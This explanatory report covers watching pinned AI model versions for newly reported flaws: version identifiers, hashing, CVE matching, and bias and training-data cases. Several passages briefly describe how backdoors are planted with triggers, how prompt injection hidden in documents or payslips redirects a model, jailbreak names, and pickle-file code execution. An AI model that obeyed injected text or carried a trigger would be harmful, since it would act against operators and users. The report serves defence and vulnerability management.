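# Monitoring a pinned AI model version for newly discovered vulnerabilities and ethical problems

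## What is a pinned model version, and why watch it after deployment?

A pinned model version is a specific release of an AI model that an organisation keeps using until it decides to change. The practice comes from ordinary software development, where teams fix the version of each code library they use so that someone else's update cannot break their product. Teams that build on large language models (LLMs), the text-generating systems behind chatbots, pin a version because they want the model to keep behaving as it did when they tested and approved it. *LLM Code Smells* (Chenail-Larcher, Mahmoudi and colleagues, 2026) lists "No Model Version Pinning" among nine poor coding practices in software that calls LLMs.

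A pinned model version doesn't change, but researchers, attackers, customers and journalists keep finding weaknesses and ethical problems in it long after its users have approved it. Somebody has to learn of those findings, work out whether they apply, and decide what to do.

A bank might use an LLM to write letters explaining to customers why it turned down their loan applications. The bank is the operator, the organisation that uses a model in its own product or work. It reaches the model over the internet through a provider, the company that develops the model or serves it to others. Suppose the bank approved Anthropic's claude-sonnet-4-6 in the spring of 2026, after checking that the letters were accurate and courteous, and pinned it. In November, *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, 2026) reported on that model and four others doing almost the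 same job.

The researchers took four datasets, including one of German credit records, and drew from each 100 cases in which a conventional predictive model had made an unfavourable decision. Each LLM received the person's details and the three factors that had weighed most in the decision, and wrote an explanation. The researchers compared explanations written when the prompt disclosed a protected characteristic, such as sex or age, with those written when it omitted the characteristic or substituted another group's. Every model showed disparities between social groups, for two reasons. First, certain values in a person's record triggered plausible but false statements, and those values were more common in some groups than in others. Second, when the prompt disclosed the protected characteristic, the LLMs explained less to groups that have historically faced discrimination or that stereotypes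 link with worse outcomes, or wrote about them more negatively.

The bank's own checks could easily have missed this, because a clerk reading one letter would find it reasonable, and the disparity appears only when somebody compares many letters across groups. The bank can act on the finding by withholding the protected characteristic, which mostly removed the differences in coverage and tone in the researchers' tests. Its own letters may not show the same problem, though, because the credit records in the study date from the 1970s and the bank's prompt will differ from the researchers'.

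### How an operator pins a version

Every request that an operator's software sends to a hosted model's provider includes a model name, which can be a version identifier or an alias. A version identifier refers to one snapshot, a frozen copy of the model, while an alias is a name that the provider can point at a newer snapshot without the operator doing anything. Pinning a model means using its version identifier. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* gives an example from the 4.5 generation, in which claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929 is a dated snapshot and claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the newest snapshot of that model. In 2025 such aliases typically moved within a week of a new release, according to Anthropic's *The next generation of Claude Models*, which advised production users to name a specific version.

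A missing date does not prove that a name is an alias, though. Anthropic has left dates out of its model names since the 4.6 generation, so the bank's claude-sonnet-4-6 looks like an alias but is a fixed snapshot. OpenAI dates some names, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, but its *GPT-6 Astra* page lists only the undated gpt-6-astra under snapshots and aliases. OpenAI's *Changelog* records that the alias gpt-5.6 routes to gpt-5.6-sol, and that the company moved chat-latest to newer models in August, October and November 2026. Google's developer documentation calls names such as gemini-3.5-flash stable, with the caveat that stable models "usually don't change". Google replaces the model behind gemini-flash-latest at each release, after two weeks' notice by email. An operator therefore has to read each provider's rules to find out whether a name is fixed.

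*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) surveyed nine providers and found that all of them offered some dated or versioned identifier, but only two published a central list of which snapshot each alias currently meant. The Chinese developer DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in nineteen months. An operator that had approved "deepseek-chat" at the start would have run a series of different models on one approval.

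Operators pin open-weight models differently, by choosing exact files, because anyone can download the weights (the numerical parameters that training produces) and run them. Hugging Face, a widely used site for sharing such models, stores each one in a repository with a change history. Each recorded state of the repository is a commit, and each commit has a hash, a string computed from the contents that changes if they change. By default, the site's software fetches the newest version on the main branch, according to Hugging Face's *Download files from the Hub*. To fix a version, the operator specifies a revision, which can be a branch, a tag (a readable label such as v1.0) or a commit hash.

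Of these, only the commit hash is a secure pin. Bandit's *B615*, a check in a tool that scans Python code for security faults, flags downloads that name only a branch or tag, because an attacker could replace the files and keep the label. Individual files can be hashed too. Hugging Face's *Hub Python Library documentation* describes a local store that identifies each file by its hash and keeps one folder per commit. An operator that records commit and file hashes can later show that it is running exactly the files it tested.

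Users of hosted models mostly cannot show this. Abraham and Bucknall found that none of the nine providers lets an outsider confirm that the model answering a request is the one in the provider's published safety tests. The obstacle does not seem to be technical, since Replicate, which hosts models for others, identifies each deployment by a content hash that an evaluator can record and check later.

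### What a pin leaves free to change

Pinning a hosted model fixes its weights, but the provider can still change much of the system that serves it. Anthropic commits to not updating the weights or configuration behind an existing identifier, but says other parts of the serving system can change: the router that directs requests, the sampling logic that picks each next word, and the safety classifiers, which are smaller systems that check inputs or outputs and can block them. If a pinned model starts to behave differently, Anthropic says the most likely cause is an infrastructure update.

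Such changes can make an operator's tests out of date. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September 2026. Three days later it fixed a fault in image encoding that had degraded both models' understanding of images. The model names stayed the same, but OpenAI announced the fix and recommended that customers who send images rerun their evaluations. Although the change was an improvement, image test results from 23 September no longer described the system in use on the 26th.

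Outsiders have trouble ruling out larger changes. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) says that providers may modify the model behind a version-pinned name, for example in response to a new jailbreak (an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to block). The paper describes this only as a possibility, and Anthropic has undertaken not to do it with its own models. The paper's test compares the numerical scores that a model assigns to possible next words, and can detect a change as small as a single step of further training. But only 23% of the reachable services on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned those scores, and GPT-6 Astra does not support them. Operators of most hosted models therefore have to trust the provider to keep a pinned version unchanged.

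The choice of host also matters. Abraham and Bucknall point out that Microsoft's Azure applies content filtering by default that OpenAI's own service does not, so the same GPT-5 model can behave differently on each. Together AI discloses the compressed numerical format it uses to serve the open-weight gpt-oss-120b, while Groq does not disclose the precision it uses for the same weights. An operator that runs an open-weight model on its own machines avoids this uncertainty because it controls the serving software, but it must also supply its own classifiers and keep that software secure.

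Other changes come from the operator. The bank might connect its letter-writing model to a document search or a customer database. Each new source of text could allow prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in the text lead the model to act against the operator's wishes. The incoming data can also shift when the bank launches a new kind of loan or starts serving customers who write in another language.

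Attackers' knowledge also changes. A jailbreak published today may work on a version that the bank approved a year ago, which raises the bank's risk although nothing in its system has changed. Pinning can even help attackers a little, because a method that works against fixed weights will keep working until someone changes the safeguards around them.

A hosted pin also expires. In its retirement schedule, OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline. The GPT-5 snapshot gpt-5-2025-08-07 shuts down on 11 December 2026, six months after notice. The schedule lists gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 for shutdown on 14 January 2027, only three months after its notice date of 14 October 2026.

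### Inward and outward monitoring

*AI Model Version Pinning*, a control (recommended safeguard) in the Fintech Open Source Foundation (FINOS) AI Governance Framework for financial institutions, lists two things to monitor continuously. The first is "drift", a decline in performance that can occur without any change to the model if the incoming data change. The second is "newly discovered vulnerabilities or ethical concerns associated with the pinned version", which institutions are to track through research and threat intelligence (assessed information about attackers and their methods).

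The two items call for different kinds of monitoring. To detect drift, the bank monitors inward by reading its own logs, sampling letters for quality, counting complaints and comparing this month with last. Outward monitoring means following what other people find, in research papers, security advisories, providers' notices and news reports. An operator needs outward monitoring to learn of attacks that nobody has yet tried on it, and inward monitoring to find faults specific to its own prompt. The rest of this report covers outward monitoring.

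The rest of the FINOS control is largely preparation, and much of it also helps with outward monitoring. FINOS asks institutions to keep an inventory of every deployed model with its pinned version, its business owner and the applications that use it, and to audit production systems against the approved versions. With an inventory, the bank can tell within minutes whether it runs the model in the November paper. FINOS also asks for logs of which version produced each transaction, decision or output, which the bank could use to find the letters the affected version wrote. Institutions should also document why they chose a version and how it performed in initial tests, and keep a tested plan for returning to the previous version if an upgrade goes wrong.

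FINOS wants institutions' contracts to require suppliers to provide release notes covering known issues and possible changes in behaviour, as well as advance notice of new versions, retirements and critical security advisories for particular versions. Providers' public notices fall well short of this. Eight of the nine providers that Abraham and Bucknall examined keep a public changelog, but only two explicitly flag changes relevant to safety. A bank that relies only on its supplier's notices will miss relevant information.

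FINOS gives outward monitoring one line. It does not name sources to follow, set a frequency, or explain how to tell a serious finding from a minor one. The last omission matters because some published findings are much more serious than others. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026), from the same month as the paper on loan letters, tested three systems on another banking task, deciding what remedy a complaint deserves: GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-mini and a third system that returns probabilities. Two LLMs, instructed to keep every fact, rewrote real US consumer complaints in 36 styles associated with different ages, places, levels of education and social positions.

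Complaints written in styles associated with older, college-educated and better-off writers received slightly but reliably more generous remedies. No gap in how often complainants were awarded money exceeded half a percentage point, and changes to relevant facts moved the decisions at least 49 times as much as style did. The larger problem for a bank is that two versions of the same complaint received different decisions about money between 2.6% and 6.3% of the time. A compliance officer who read only that LLMs favour educated writers would probably miss this inconsistency.

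### Flaws, hazards, vulnerabilities and incidents

People who report problems in AI use several overlapping words for them. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a shared system for reporting such problems, treats "flaw" as the broadest term. It defines "hazard" and "vulnerability" identically, as conditions that may lead to an incident, but notes that safety engineers tend to use the first word and security specialists the second. For an operator, the practical difference is whether an attacker is involved, so the table separates the two terms on that basis.

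| Term | Meaning | Example at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw | Any condition or behaviour that allows a breach of a safety, security or ethical policy | The model explains less to some groups of applicants |
| Hazard | A condition that may lead to an incident, with or without an attacker | The prompt discloses each applicant's age and sex |
| Vulnerability | A flaw that an attacker can exploit | Hidden text in an uploaded payslip can alter the letter |
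| Incident | An event in which a flaw has already led to harm, loss or a breach of policy | A customer abandons a valid appeal because of a false explanation |

One problem can fit several of these rows over time. The uneven explanations are a flaw from the day the bank starts using the model, whether or not anyone has noticed, and they lead to an incident when they harm a customer.

### From a finding to a response

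For the bank, the paper on loan letters sets off six pieces of work, and each depends on the one before.

1. Learn: someone at the bank has to find out that the paper exists.
2. Match: they establish whether the model in the paper is the version the bank runs.
3. Check: they test whether the problem appears with the bank's own prompt, data and safeguards.
4. Rate: they judge how much harm it could do, to how many people, and how soon.
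5. Respond: the bank cannot repair the model's weights, so it changes something around them, such as removing age and sex from the prompt, or moves to another version.
6. Notify: the bank tells those who need to know, who may include the provider, a regulator and the customers who received the letters.

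## What kinds of flaw come to light after a version is in use?

A flaw in a deployed AI system can lie in the model's weights, its training data, the provider's safeguards, the software that loads and serves the model, or the application the operator has built around it. The location largely determines who can fix the flaw and whether pinning the version preserves the flaw.

Not every wrong output is a flaw. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) give the example of a spam filter in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*. Users expect it to miss some spam, so a report of one missed email is of little use, but a report of an easy way to get any email past the filter is valuable. A few failures are so serious that a single case counts as a flaw. For failures between those extremes, somebody has to collect many outputs and look for a pattern. Flaws surface late partly because the pattern may concern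 a group or topic that nobody thought to compare before release.

### Where flaws lie

A model's weights hold everything it learned in training, including things nobody meant to teach it. In November 2025 the security firm CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, wrote less secure code when the prompt mentioned politically sensitive subjects such as Tibet, Falun Gong or the Uyghurs. The rate of vulnerabilities rose by nearly 50% (Underhill, 2025, *CrowdStrike Finds Bias Triggers That Weaken DeepSeek-R1 Code Safety*). A team that tested the model only on neutral prompts would have had no reason to suspect this.

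Attackers can also plant a flaw called a backdoor in the weights. The model then behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, such as an odd phrase or a small mark in an image, which makes it produce the output the attacker wants. Attackers do this by adding training examples that pair the trigger with that output, or by altering the model file. Ordinary tests miss the backdoor because they don't contain the trigger. The 2023 entries in AVID's *Database*, the public catalogue of the AI Vulnerability Database project, include a backdoor attack on deep-learning models in mobile apps. Pinning by commit hash doesn't protect operators if the backdoor was there from the start, because the hash only proves that they have the file they chose.

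Flaws in the training data can reach users when a model memorises passages and reproduces them. A language model learns to predict the next word, so it can memorise a passage word for word if the passage appears many times in the data. On 27 December 2023 the New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT had been trained on its articles without permission, and offered verbatim passages as evidence. Memorised text is a copyright problem for an operator, and also a privacy problem if it includes personal details. Testers now routinely check for memorised text. AVID's records from February 2026 on the open-weight model Kimi-K2-Instruct-0905 include fill-in-the-gap tests built on text from the Guardian and the New York Times.

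Providers' safeguards fail when a request is worded in a way they do not detect. AVID added dozens of jailbreaks dated 19 February 2026, and names such as "Urgent Health Inquiry", "Screenplay Deception" and "Leetspeak Unicode" suggest how varied the disguises are. Because some safeguards are separate from the model's weights, the provider may be able to block a jailbreak without changing the pinned version.

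The software that loads a model can let an attacker run code on the operator's machine before the model produces any output. Many older model files use pickle, a Python format that stores instructions for rebuilding the saved object. Python carries out those instructions when it opens the file, including any that an attacker has added. The newer safetensors format avoids this by storing only the model's numbers and a description of how they are arranged. A configuration file can also be used in an attack. CVE-2025-1550, published in March 2025, describes a crafted file for Keras, a machine-learning library, that runs an attacker's code as the model loads.

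Scanners that check model files help, but they have flaws too. AVID lists four in picklescan, a tool that searches pickle files for dangerous instructions, all from two weeks in February and March 2025. Two let a malicious file past the scan, one of them just because the file had a non-standard extension, and two crashed the scanner. An operator that relies on such a scanner has to keep it patched as well.

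Flaws in the operator's application often come from what the model can read and do. Cursor, an AI coding tool, lets users give its agent outside documentation to consult. CVE-2025-32018, dated 8 April 2025, records that prompt injection in malicious documentation could make the agent write files where it should not. This flaw required both the documentation feature and the permission to write files. The same combination could arise at the bank if its letter-writing model read uploaded payslips and could also update customer records. Ethical flaws can also start in the application, as when the bank's prompt includes an applicant's age and sex.

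### The same sentence with a different country

*Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) reproduces AVID report 2025-R0002, which describes a flaw in the weights of a small open-weight model that classifies the sentiment of text as positive or negative. The model is a version of DistilBERT that its developers fine-tuned (trained further) on SST-2, a collection of labelled sentences from film reviews. According to the report, the finding came from a tweet of 19 March 2022, which showed the model scoring "This film was filmed in [country]" differently for India and Iraq. AVID files the flaw under ethics, in the subcategories of discrimination and group fairness.

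Anyone can build such a test by writing a neutral sentence with a gap, filling the gap with one country after another and recording the model's score each time. Only the country's name changes, so any difference between the scores comes from the name. The model's Hugging Face page, *DistilBERT base uncased finetuned SST-2*, gives the probability of a positive label as 0.89 for France and 0.08 for Afghanistan.

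The model has no neutral label, so even a fair version would have to score the sentence somewhere between 0 and 1. The flaw is the gap between the French and Afghan scores, and neither score is wrong by itself. A company that counted every score above 0.5 as praise would classify the French sentence as praise and the Afghan one as a complaint.

One sentence is weak evidence, however. A fuller test would use several wordings and include plainly positive and negative sentences, to see whether the country's name affects the score only when the text is neutral or can also override a stated opinion. It would also vary the country's role, because a country that attacks may score differently from one that is attacked. An operator should take its test sentences from the kind of text it processes. The study of loan letters applied the same principle to whole records instead of single sentences.

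AVID classes the report as an advisory, meaning a qualitative evaluation based on several incidents, rather than as a measurement with data and a metric. The finding also applies beyond film locations. In September 2023 Language Log's *Annals of AI bias* (2023) tried the model on types of food. The post and its comments report that Indian food scored as positive, while Cantonese food, Polish food and barbecue all scored as strongly negative. One reader noted that India also did well in the film sentence. The model's page says the biased predictions could target underrepresented populations, but that explanation looks too simple. Training seems to have given many ordinary words positive or negative associations, and some of those words happen to name nationalities.

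The model's overall accuracy of 91.3% on its standard test does not reveal this. Larger and newer models share the general problem. CEA-List's *Analyzing and reducing political bias in large language models*, a summary of 2025 research by the French institute, reports that LLMs' sentiment scores vary with the politician named in the text. Replacing the politicians' names with anonymous labels halved the bias without reducing performance.

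The finding took nearly three years to reach a database. In xfyun's copy of the repository, *distilbert-base-uncased-finetuned-sst-2-english*, the original weights are dated 10 January 2020 and the bias warning 22 March 2022, three days after the tweet. AVID's report is dated 17 January 2025. An operator that pinned the model in early 2020 would have run it for more than two years before the warning and about five before the AVID entry. Waiting for a CVE entry would not have helped, because bias usually falls outside the CVE programme's definition of a vulnerability.

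The warning went into the model card, the descriptive page stored alongside the weights, but the weights did not change. An operator that had pinned a commit from before March 2022 would therefore have the flawed weights and an old card without the warning, so it needs to check the current card too. Many users may not have read either card. Language Log noted more than 3.7 million downloads in a single month, a year and a half after the warning appeared.

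### Abuse images in a training set

Some ethical problems concern how a model was made. The German non-profit LAION published LAION-5B, a dataset for AI research that lists more than 5.8 billion links to images on the public web, with captions. Runway, a New York company, used part of it to train Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open-weight image generator. On 20 December 2023, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) reported that the dataset included many hundreds of known images of child sexual abuse.

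Thiel and colleagues at the Stanford Internet Observatory checked the images without viewing them, by submitting links to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that compares an image's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection confirmed matches where it could. The team checked more than 32 million entries and validated 1,008 images, according to The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023).

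The true number is uncertain. Thiel told Hendrix (2023), in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, that about 30% of the links they checked were already dead, so models trained earlier may have learned from images that the researchers could not examine. Thiel guessed that the total could be two to five times what they had found. LAION (2024) later compared the whole dataset with more than 16 million fingerprints from child-protection organisations and removed 2,236 links, including Stanford's 1,008. LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound because many of the links are probably dead, but it covers only images that the organisations already knew about, so it does not rule out Thiel's higher guesses.

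LAION took its datasets offline on 19 December, the day before the report came out. It complained that it had learned of the findings from the press, although Stanford had known of them for weeks or months. According to Thiel, the project began after an outside party found what it thought was problematic content and could not get anyone to act. 404 Media also found public chats from as early as 2021 in which LAION's leaders discussed the possibility of such images.

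Withdrawing the dataset did not change the models already trained on it. The Stanford report recommended withdrawing models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 where feasible, unless they had safety measures. Nine days after publication, Thiel knew of no model that had been removed, and said that most of the harm lay in the models. Stable Diffusion 1.5 stayed on Hugging Face for another eight months. Users downloaded it more than 6 million times in the month before it disappeared, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024).

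Runway removed the model on 29 August 2024. According to The Star's *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* (2024), Runway called the removal a "planned deprecation of research models" and of code that nobody was actively maintaining. Hugging Face told IEEE Spectrum that it had not taken the model down itself. Civitai, another site for sharing models, kept the model and hundreds of derivatives, and said it did not know what data the model was trained on. LAION released its cleaned dataset on 30 August.

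None of these events changed the outputs of a pinned copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5. A furniture shop using it to illustrate a catalogue would have received the same pictures on 21 December 2023 as on the 18th, and its regression tests (fixed checks rerun to see whether anything has become worse) would have passed. The shop could have learned of the problem only from outside sources, and Runway's removal notice would not have helped because it did not mention the abuse images.

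People disagree about what should follow. 404 Media's *Massive AI dataset back online after being cleaned of child sexual abuse material* quotes the Stanford researchers' view that the abuse images probably have some influence on a model's outputs, but not necessarily a drastic one beyond the model's existing ability to combine sexual content with images of children. The researchers were also concerned that repeated copies reinforce the images of particular victims. The safety experts writing in IEEE Spectrum went further and argued that even harmless uses of such models revictimise the children in the training images. The furniture shop might reply that giving up the model would not undo the abuse. Testing the pictures the model produces cannot settle that disagreement, because the objection is to how the model was trained.

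In 2022, Google decided not to release its image generator Imagen, which it had built on a LAION dataset, after an audit found pornographic images, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes in the data (Fortune, 2023). Operators can rarely inspect a model's training data to make this judgement themselves. Thiel could examine LAION-5B because LAION had published it, and suspected that other image generators have the same problem to varying degrees. The absence of reports of abuse images in a closed model's training data may only mean that no outsider has been able to examine it.

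### One version, a family or every model

A flaw can belong to one version, to a family of related models or to nearly all models of a kind. The clearest version-specific flaws appear with an update, such as the 2025 change that made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering. CrowdStrike's finding concerns one model, DeepSeek-R1. Schneider and Hagendorff (2024) tested ten popular Stable Diffusion models and found that none refused to produce harmful images, and that the violent images showed Black people disproportionately often. Many of AVID's jailbreaks are labelled "Multiple Model" because they worked on more than one model.

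Ordinary software has a similar pattern. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes four levels at which a vulnerability can occur. A bad configuration affects one installation. A coding mistake affects certain versions of a product. A mistake in a protocol, the agreed way for programs to communicate, affects every program that follows it, and a weakness in an algorithm affects everything built on it. When cryptographers broke the DES encryption algorithm in the early 1990s, every protocol that relied on it inherited the weakness.

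Nearly all LLMs are vulnerable to prompt injection. An LLM receives its operator's instructions and the documents it processes as one stream of text, and has no fully reliable way to tell them apart. Switching to another LLM may make attacks succeed less often, but an application that reads outside text still has to allow for successful attacks.

Changing versions may remove a flaw specific to one release, but it often does little about a flaw that several models share. In the study of loan letters, all five models showed disparities, so the bank could not have solved the problem by switching to another of them. A flaw may seem specific to one version only because researchers have not tested other models, so the operator should not assume that a closely related model is free of it until someone has checked.

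### What derived models inherit

Fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights by training it on a further, usually much smaller, dataset. This changes the behaviour the new examples relate to, but may leave the rest almost unchanged. A bias, a memorised passage or a backdoor can therefore survive, especially if nothing in the new data triggers it.

A warning about a flaw in one model may be missing from the models fine-tuned from it. Hugging Face lists 141 models that users have fine-tuned from the sentiment model with the country bias. One of them, shahd882's *my-sentiment-model*, has an empty model card. Its additional training data appear to be IMDb film reviews, so there is no obvious reason for the country bias to have disappeared. An operator that chose this model would have to trace it back to its base model to find the warning, then run the country test to see whether the bias remains.

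Changing a model's file format can remove a security risk, but it isn't meant to change the model's biases. Hugging Face's *ONNX convert DistilBERT base uncased finetuned SST-2* is the same sentiment model in another format, and its page rightly repeats the bias warning, because conversion is meant to preserve the model's behaviour. The original repository also offers a safetensors copy of the weights. An operator that switches to this copy removes the risk of running malicious pickle code but keeps the biased scores.

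Stable Diffusion 1.5 has far more derived models, probably thousands by Thiel's estimate. Fine-tuning can add flaws as well as preserve them, and users have trained many of these models specifically to produce explicit images. Others may never produce anything objectionable, but all of them come from weights that Runway trained on part of LAION-5B. An operator that objects to the original model because of its training data therefore has the same reason to object to every model derived from it.

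## How is a reported flaw matched to a particular version?

Security teams find known flaws in ordinary software by comparing a list of the software they run with published records of vulnerable software. This works when the list and the records use the same names and version numbers. Models are harder to match because they have fewer agreed names and people copy, compress and retrain them. An operator therefore needs more detailed records for a model than for a code library, and has to do part of the comparison by hand.

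### How the method works for software

Matching a flaw to a version starts with an inventory of the software in use. A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists each component of a product and its version, including third-party libraries. If there is no SBOM, a scanner can inspect a machine and identify the installed software from its files or responses.

Somebody also has to publish a record of each flaw. Most security teams rely on Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), the international system that gives each publicly known software vulnerability an identifier. The CVE Program authorises software companies, researchers and other organisations to write the records as numbering authorities. Alrich (2026), in *Why is PURL so important for software security?*, counted 498 numbering authorities and 323,000 records at the end of March 2026. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority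 (CNA) Operational Rules* (2025), a record must name at least one product that has or might have the vulnerability, and should list the versions that fix it.

A scanner then compares the inventory with the records. In an example from Spring and colleagues, a scanner finds version 2.2.31 of the Apache web server, and a simple lookup shows that this version has the vulnerability CVE-2017-9788 and that the owner should install a newer version. Version numbers run in order, so a record that lists "3.2.9 and earlier" covers many releases at once.

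A flaw without a CVE identifier can easily be missed in this process, because the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) accepts only entries that have one. Spring and colleagues explain that when US security rules tell federal civilian agencies to patch all known vulnerabilities, people usually take "known" to mean listed in the NVD.

Even for software, the comparison often fails because vulnerability records lack standard product names. The NVD labels products in a format called Common Platform Enumeration (CPE). According to Energy Central's *A big step forward for CVE*, the NVD has added these labels to only about half of new CVE records since February 2024. A search by CPE name will therefore miss, on average, about half of a product's newer vulnerabilities without warning the user.

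A newer kind of name for open-source software, the package URL or purl, is a line of text that identifies a package by its source, owner, name and version. It can also include details such as a path to one file, according to *purl spec*. The CVE Program added purls to its record format on 29 October 2025. In these records, purls are optional, must accompany another identifier and cannot contain a version, according to the CVE Program's *CNA Fall Technical Workshop Meeting Summaries* (2025). A scanner therefore has to read the affected versions from elsewhere in the record. Participants at that workshop complained that numbering authorities fill in the field for affected products inconsistently.

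At a forum in July, the CVE Program (2026) heard that inconsistent names and incomplete identifiers were still producing false alarms, which staff had to sort out by hand. Aubrey Olandt of the software company Red Hat suggested listing the purl of each component's original source in the SBOM and searching for those purls. The same idea would help with models, because an operator that lists the base model of each fine-tuned model can find the fine-tuned models built on a base when somebody reports a flaw in it.

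### What an operator has to record about a model

The record an operator needs depends on where the flaw is. If the flaw is in a library that loads the model, the operator can look up the library's version, which is the ordinary method. If the flaw is in the weights, the operator needs to know exactly which weights it has. A weakness in a provider's safeguards may depend on the host and the date, and a flaw in the application may depend on the prompt and the connected tools.

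| Record | What it identifies | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Commit hash | The state of a whole repository | Two commits can contain the same weights |
| File hash | The exact bytes of one file | A converted copy has a different hash |
| Package URL | A package's source, name and version | The name changes if the repository moves |
| AI bill of materials | The model, its base model, data and software | The supplier may leave things out |
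| Dated API identifier | A provider's snapshot | It does not cover the serving system |
| System prompt, settings and safeguards | The conditions in which the model runs | Outsiders rarely know them, so reports seldom match them exactly |

An AI bill of materials extends the SBOM to things that ordinary software lacks. Fazelnia, Moshtari and Mirakhorli (2024), in *Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software*, propose that it describe a model's components, its dependencies, and its ethical, environmental and usage limits. Their worked example also covers the model's architecture and the source of its training data. If the furniture shop that used Stable Diffusion 1.5 had listed LAION-5B in its inventory as the model's training data, it could have found the model on the day of the Stanford report by searching for the dataset's name.

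The operator of a hosted model cannot compute a hash, so they must use the provider's identifier instead. An alias is useful only with a log of which snapshot it pointed to on each date. The bank's inventory entry might list Anthropic as the provider, claude-sonnet-4-6 as the version, the date of approval, the sampling settings, and any connected data sources and filters. It should also include the full system prompt, meaning the instructions sent with every request.

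When the paper on loan letters came out, the bank would have needed both its model version and its prompt to judge whether the findings applied to it. The bank could use the version to confirm that the researchers tested its model, and the prompt to check whether it gives the model age and sex, as the researchers did in some tests. If the bank rewrites its prompt in July, it should keep the old text and the dates it was in use, because that text was used for the June letters.

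### Matching one report to one model

The sentiment model with the country bias has a published package URL. The security company Robust Intelligence gave it as an example in March 2023, in Robust Intelligence's *Introducing the AI Risk Database* (2023):

`pkg:huggingface/distilbert-base-uncased-finetuned-sst-2-english@da4550f926c3cc88b2a4617ce78db8145801a8f5`

Every package URL starts with "pkg". The next part, "huggingface", is the site, followed by the model's name. The 40 characters after the @ sign are the commit hash, which serves as the version. This URL has no owner's name because the model's address on Hugging Face did not include one in 2023.

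Suppose a company has this line in its inventory and reads AVID's report on the bias. The report, which Krawczyk and colleagues reproduce, refers to "distilbert/distilbert-base-uncased-finetuned-sst-2-english". The model's name now begins with its owner, "distilbert". A program that compares the two names character by character will find no match, even though they refer to the same repository. The company can confirm that they do by following the old address, which Hugging Face redirects to the new one. To automate the match, it would have to store each model's former names.

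Next, the company has to compare versions, but AVID's report gives no commit, and some reporting forms do not ask for the version. Listing a commit might also have misled the company. The bias warning of March 2022 created a new commit without changing the weights. If AVID had listed only that commit, a strict comparison would have marked every other commit as unaffected, including those with identical weights. Commit hashes also have no natural order. A scanner can determine from the version numbers that 3.2.8 came before 3.2.9, but it needs the repository's history to put two commits in order.

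The company should therefore compare the hash of the weights file in its own commit with the hash of the file that the report concerns. If the hashes match, the weights are the same and the report applies. The company also needs to know which file its software loads, because the repository offers the weights in several formats, each with its own hash.

### Renamed, compressed and fine-tuned copies

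Anyone can download the sentiment model and upload it again under another name. The copy's package URL will share only the site's name with the original's, but the weights file will have the same hash if nobody has altered it. Robust Intelligence used this property in its AI Risk Database, a free catalogue that covered more than 170,000 models at launch. It listed the files in each model version, so users could see when different models shared a file.

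Exact hashes work well for finding a known malicious file. Krawczyk and colleagues list the hashes of four such files from two Hugging Face repositories, which the security company ReversingLabs had investigated. An operator can hash all its model files and search for those four values. A match is very strong evidence that it has the malicious file. Finding no match proves much less, because an attacker can completely change a file's hash by changing a single byte.

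Harmless changes to a model file also change its hash, which makes matching harder. Compressing a model usually means storing each weight with fewer digits to save memory. The compressed model behaves much like the original and probably has the same biases, but its hash is different. Converting a file from pickle to safetensors also changes the hash, even if every weight keeps its value.

Fine-tuning usually changes the weights, so the file's hash no longer matches the original's. Some fine-tuned models instead come as a small add-on file that the operator loads with the original weights, and the hash of the original file still matches. For other fine-tuned models, the operator needs a record of the base model, such as the model card or bill of materials, which may be missing. The fine-tuned sentiment model with the empty model card could not be matched by its name or file hash.

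Similarity hashing could find some of these copies. A similarity hash is designed to change only a little when a file changes slightly. Krawczyk and colleagues describe several methods, some of which come from malware analysis, which has to deal with attackers who routinely alter files to avoid exact matches. Fuzzy hashing looks for parts that two files share. TLSH and LZJD reduce each file to a short summary and compare the summaries to score similarity.

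Deep hashing turns features of a model, such as its weights, its architecture or the way it splits text, into a string of ones and zeros. Similar models should get similar strings. The number of positions at which two strings differ, called the Hamming distance, measures how different the models are. For example, 10110100 and 10110110 differ in one position, so their distance is 1.

Krawczyk and colleagues suggest adapting these methods to models, but somebody would have to test how well they work. Methods that compare bytes should recognise a copy with an edited description or a few altered instructions. They may do badly on a fine-tuned model, because training can change almost every weight slightly and leave few long stretches of bytes intact. Deep hashing seems more promising for fine-tuned models, since it can compare the weights as numbers. The operator would also have to choose a cut-off,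 since a loose one would flag unrelated models that share a popular architecture and a strict one would miss heavily modified copies.

A high similarity score shows only that two models are probably related. Fine-tuning may have removed the flaw, so the operator still has to test for it.

### How many CVE records concern AI

Operators that already scan for CVEs might hope that the same scan will cover their models. Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, examined about 128,000 CVE records from 2021 to 2025 to see how many concerned AI. An actor-critic system of several AI agents, in which one proposes an answer and another criticises it, sorted the records into three groups: unrelated to AI, traditional vulnerabilities in the AI supply chain, and "adversarial AI", meaning attacks directed at AI itself. The system then matched the adversarial group to a list of attack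 types from NIST, the US standards agency.

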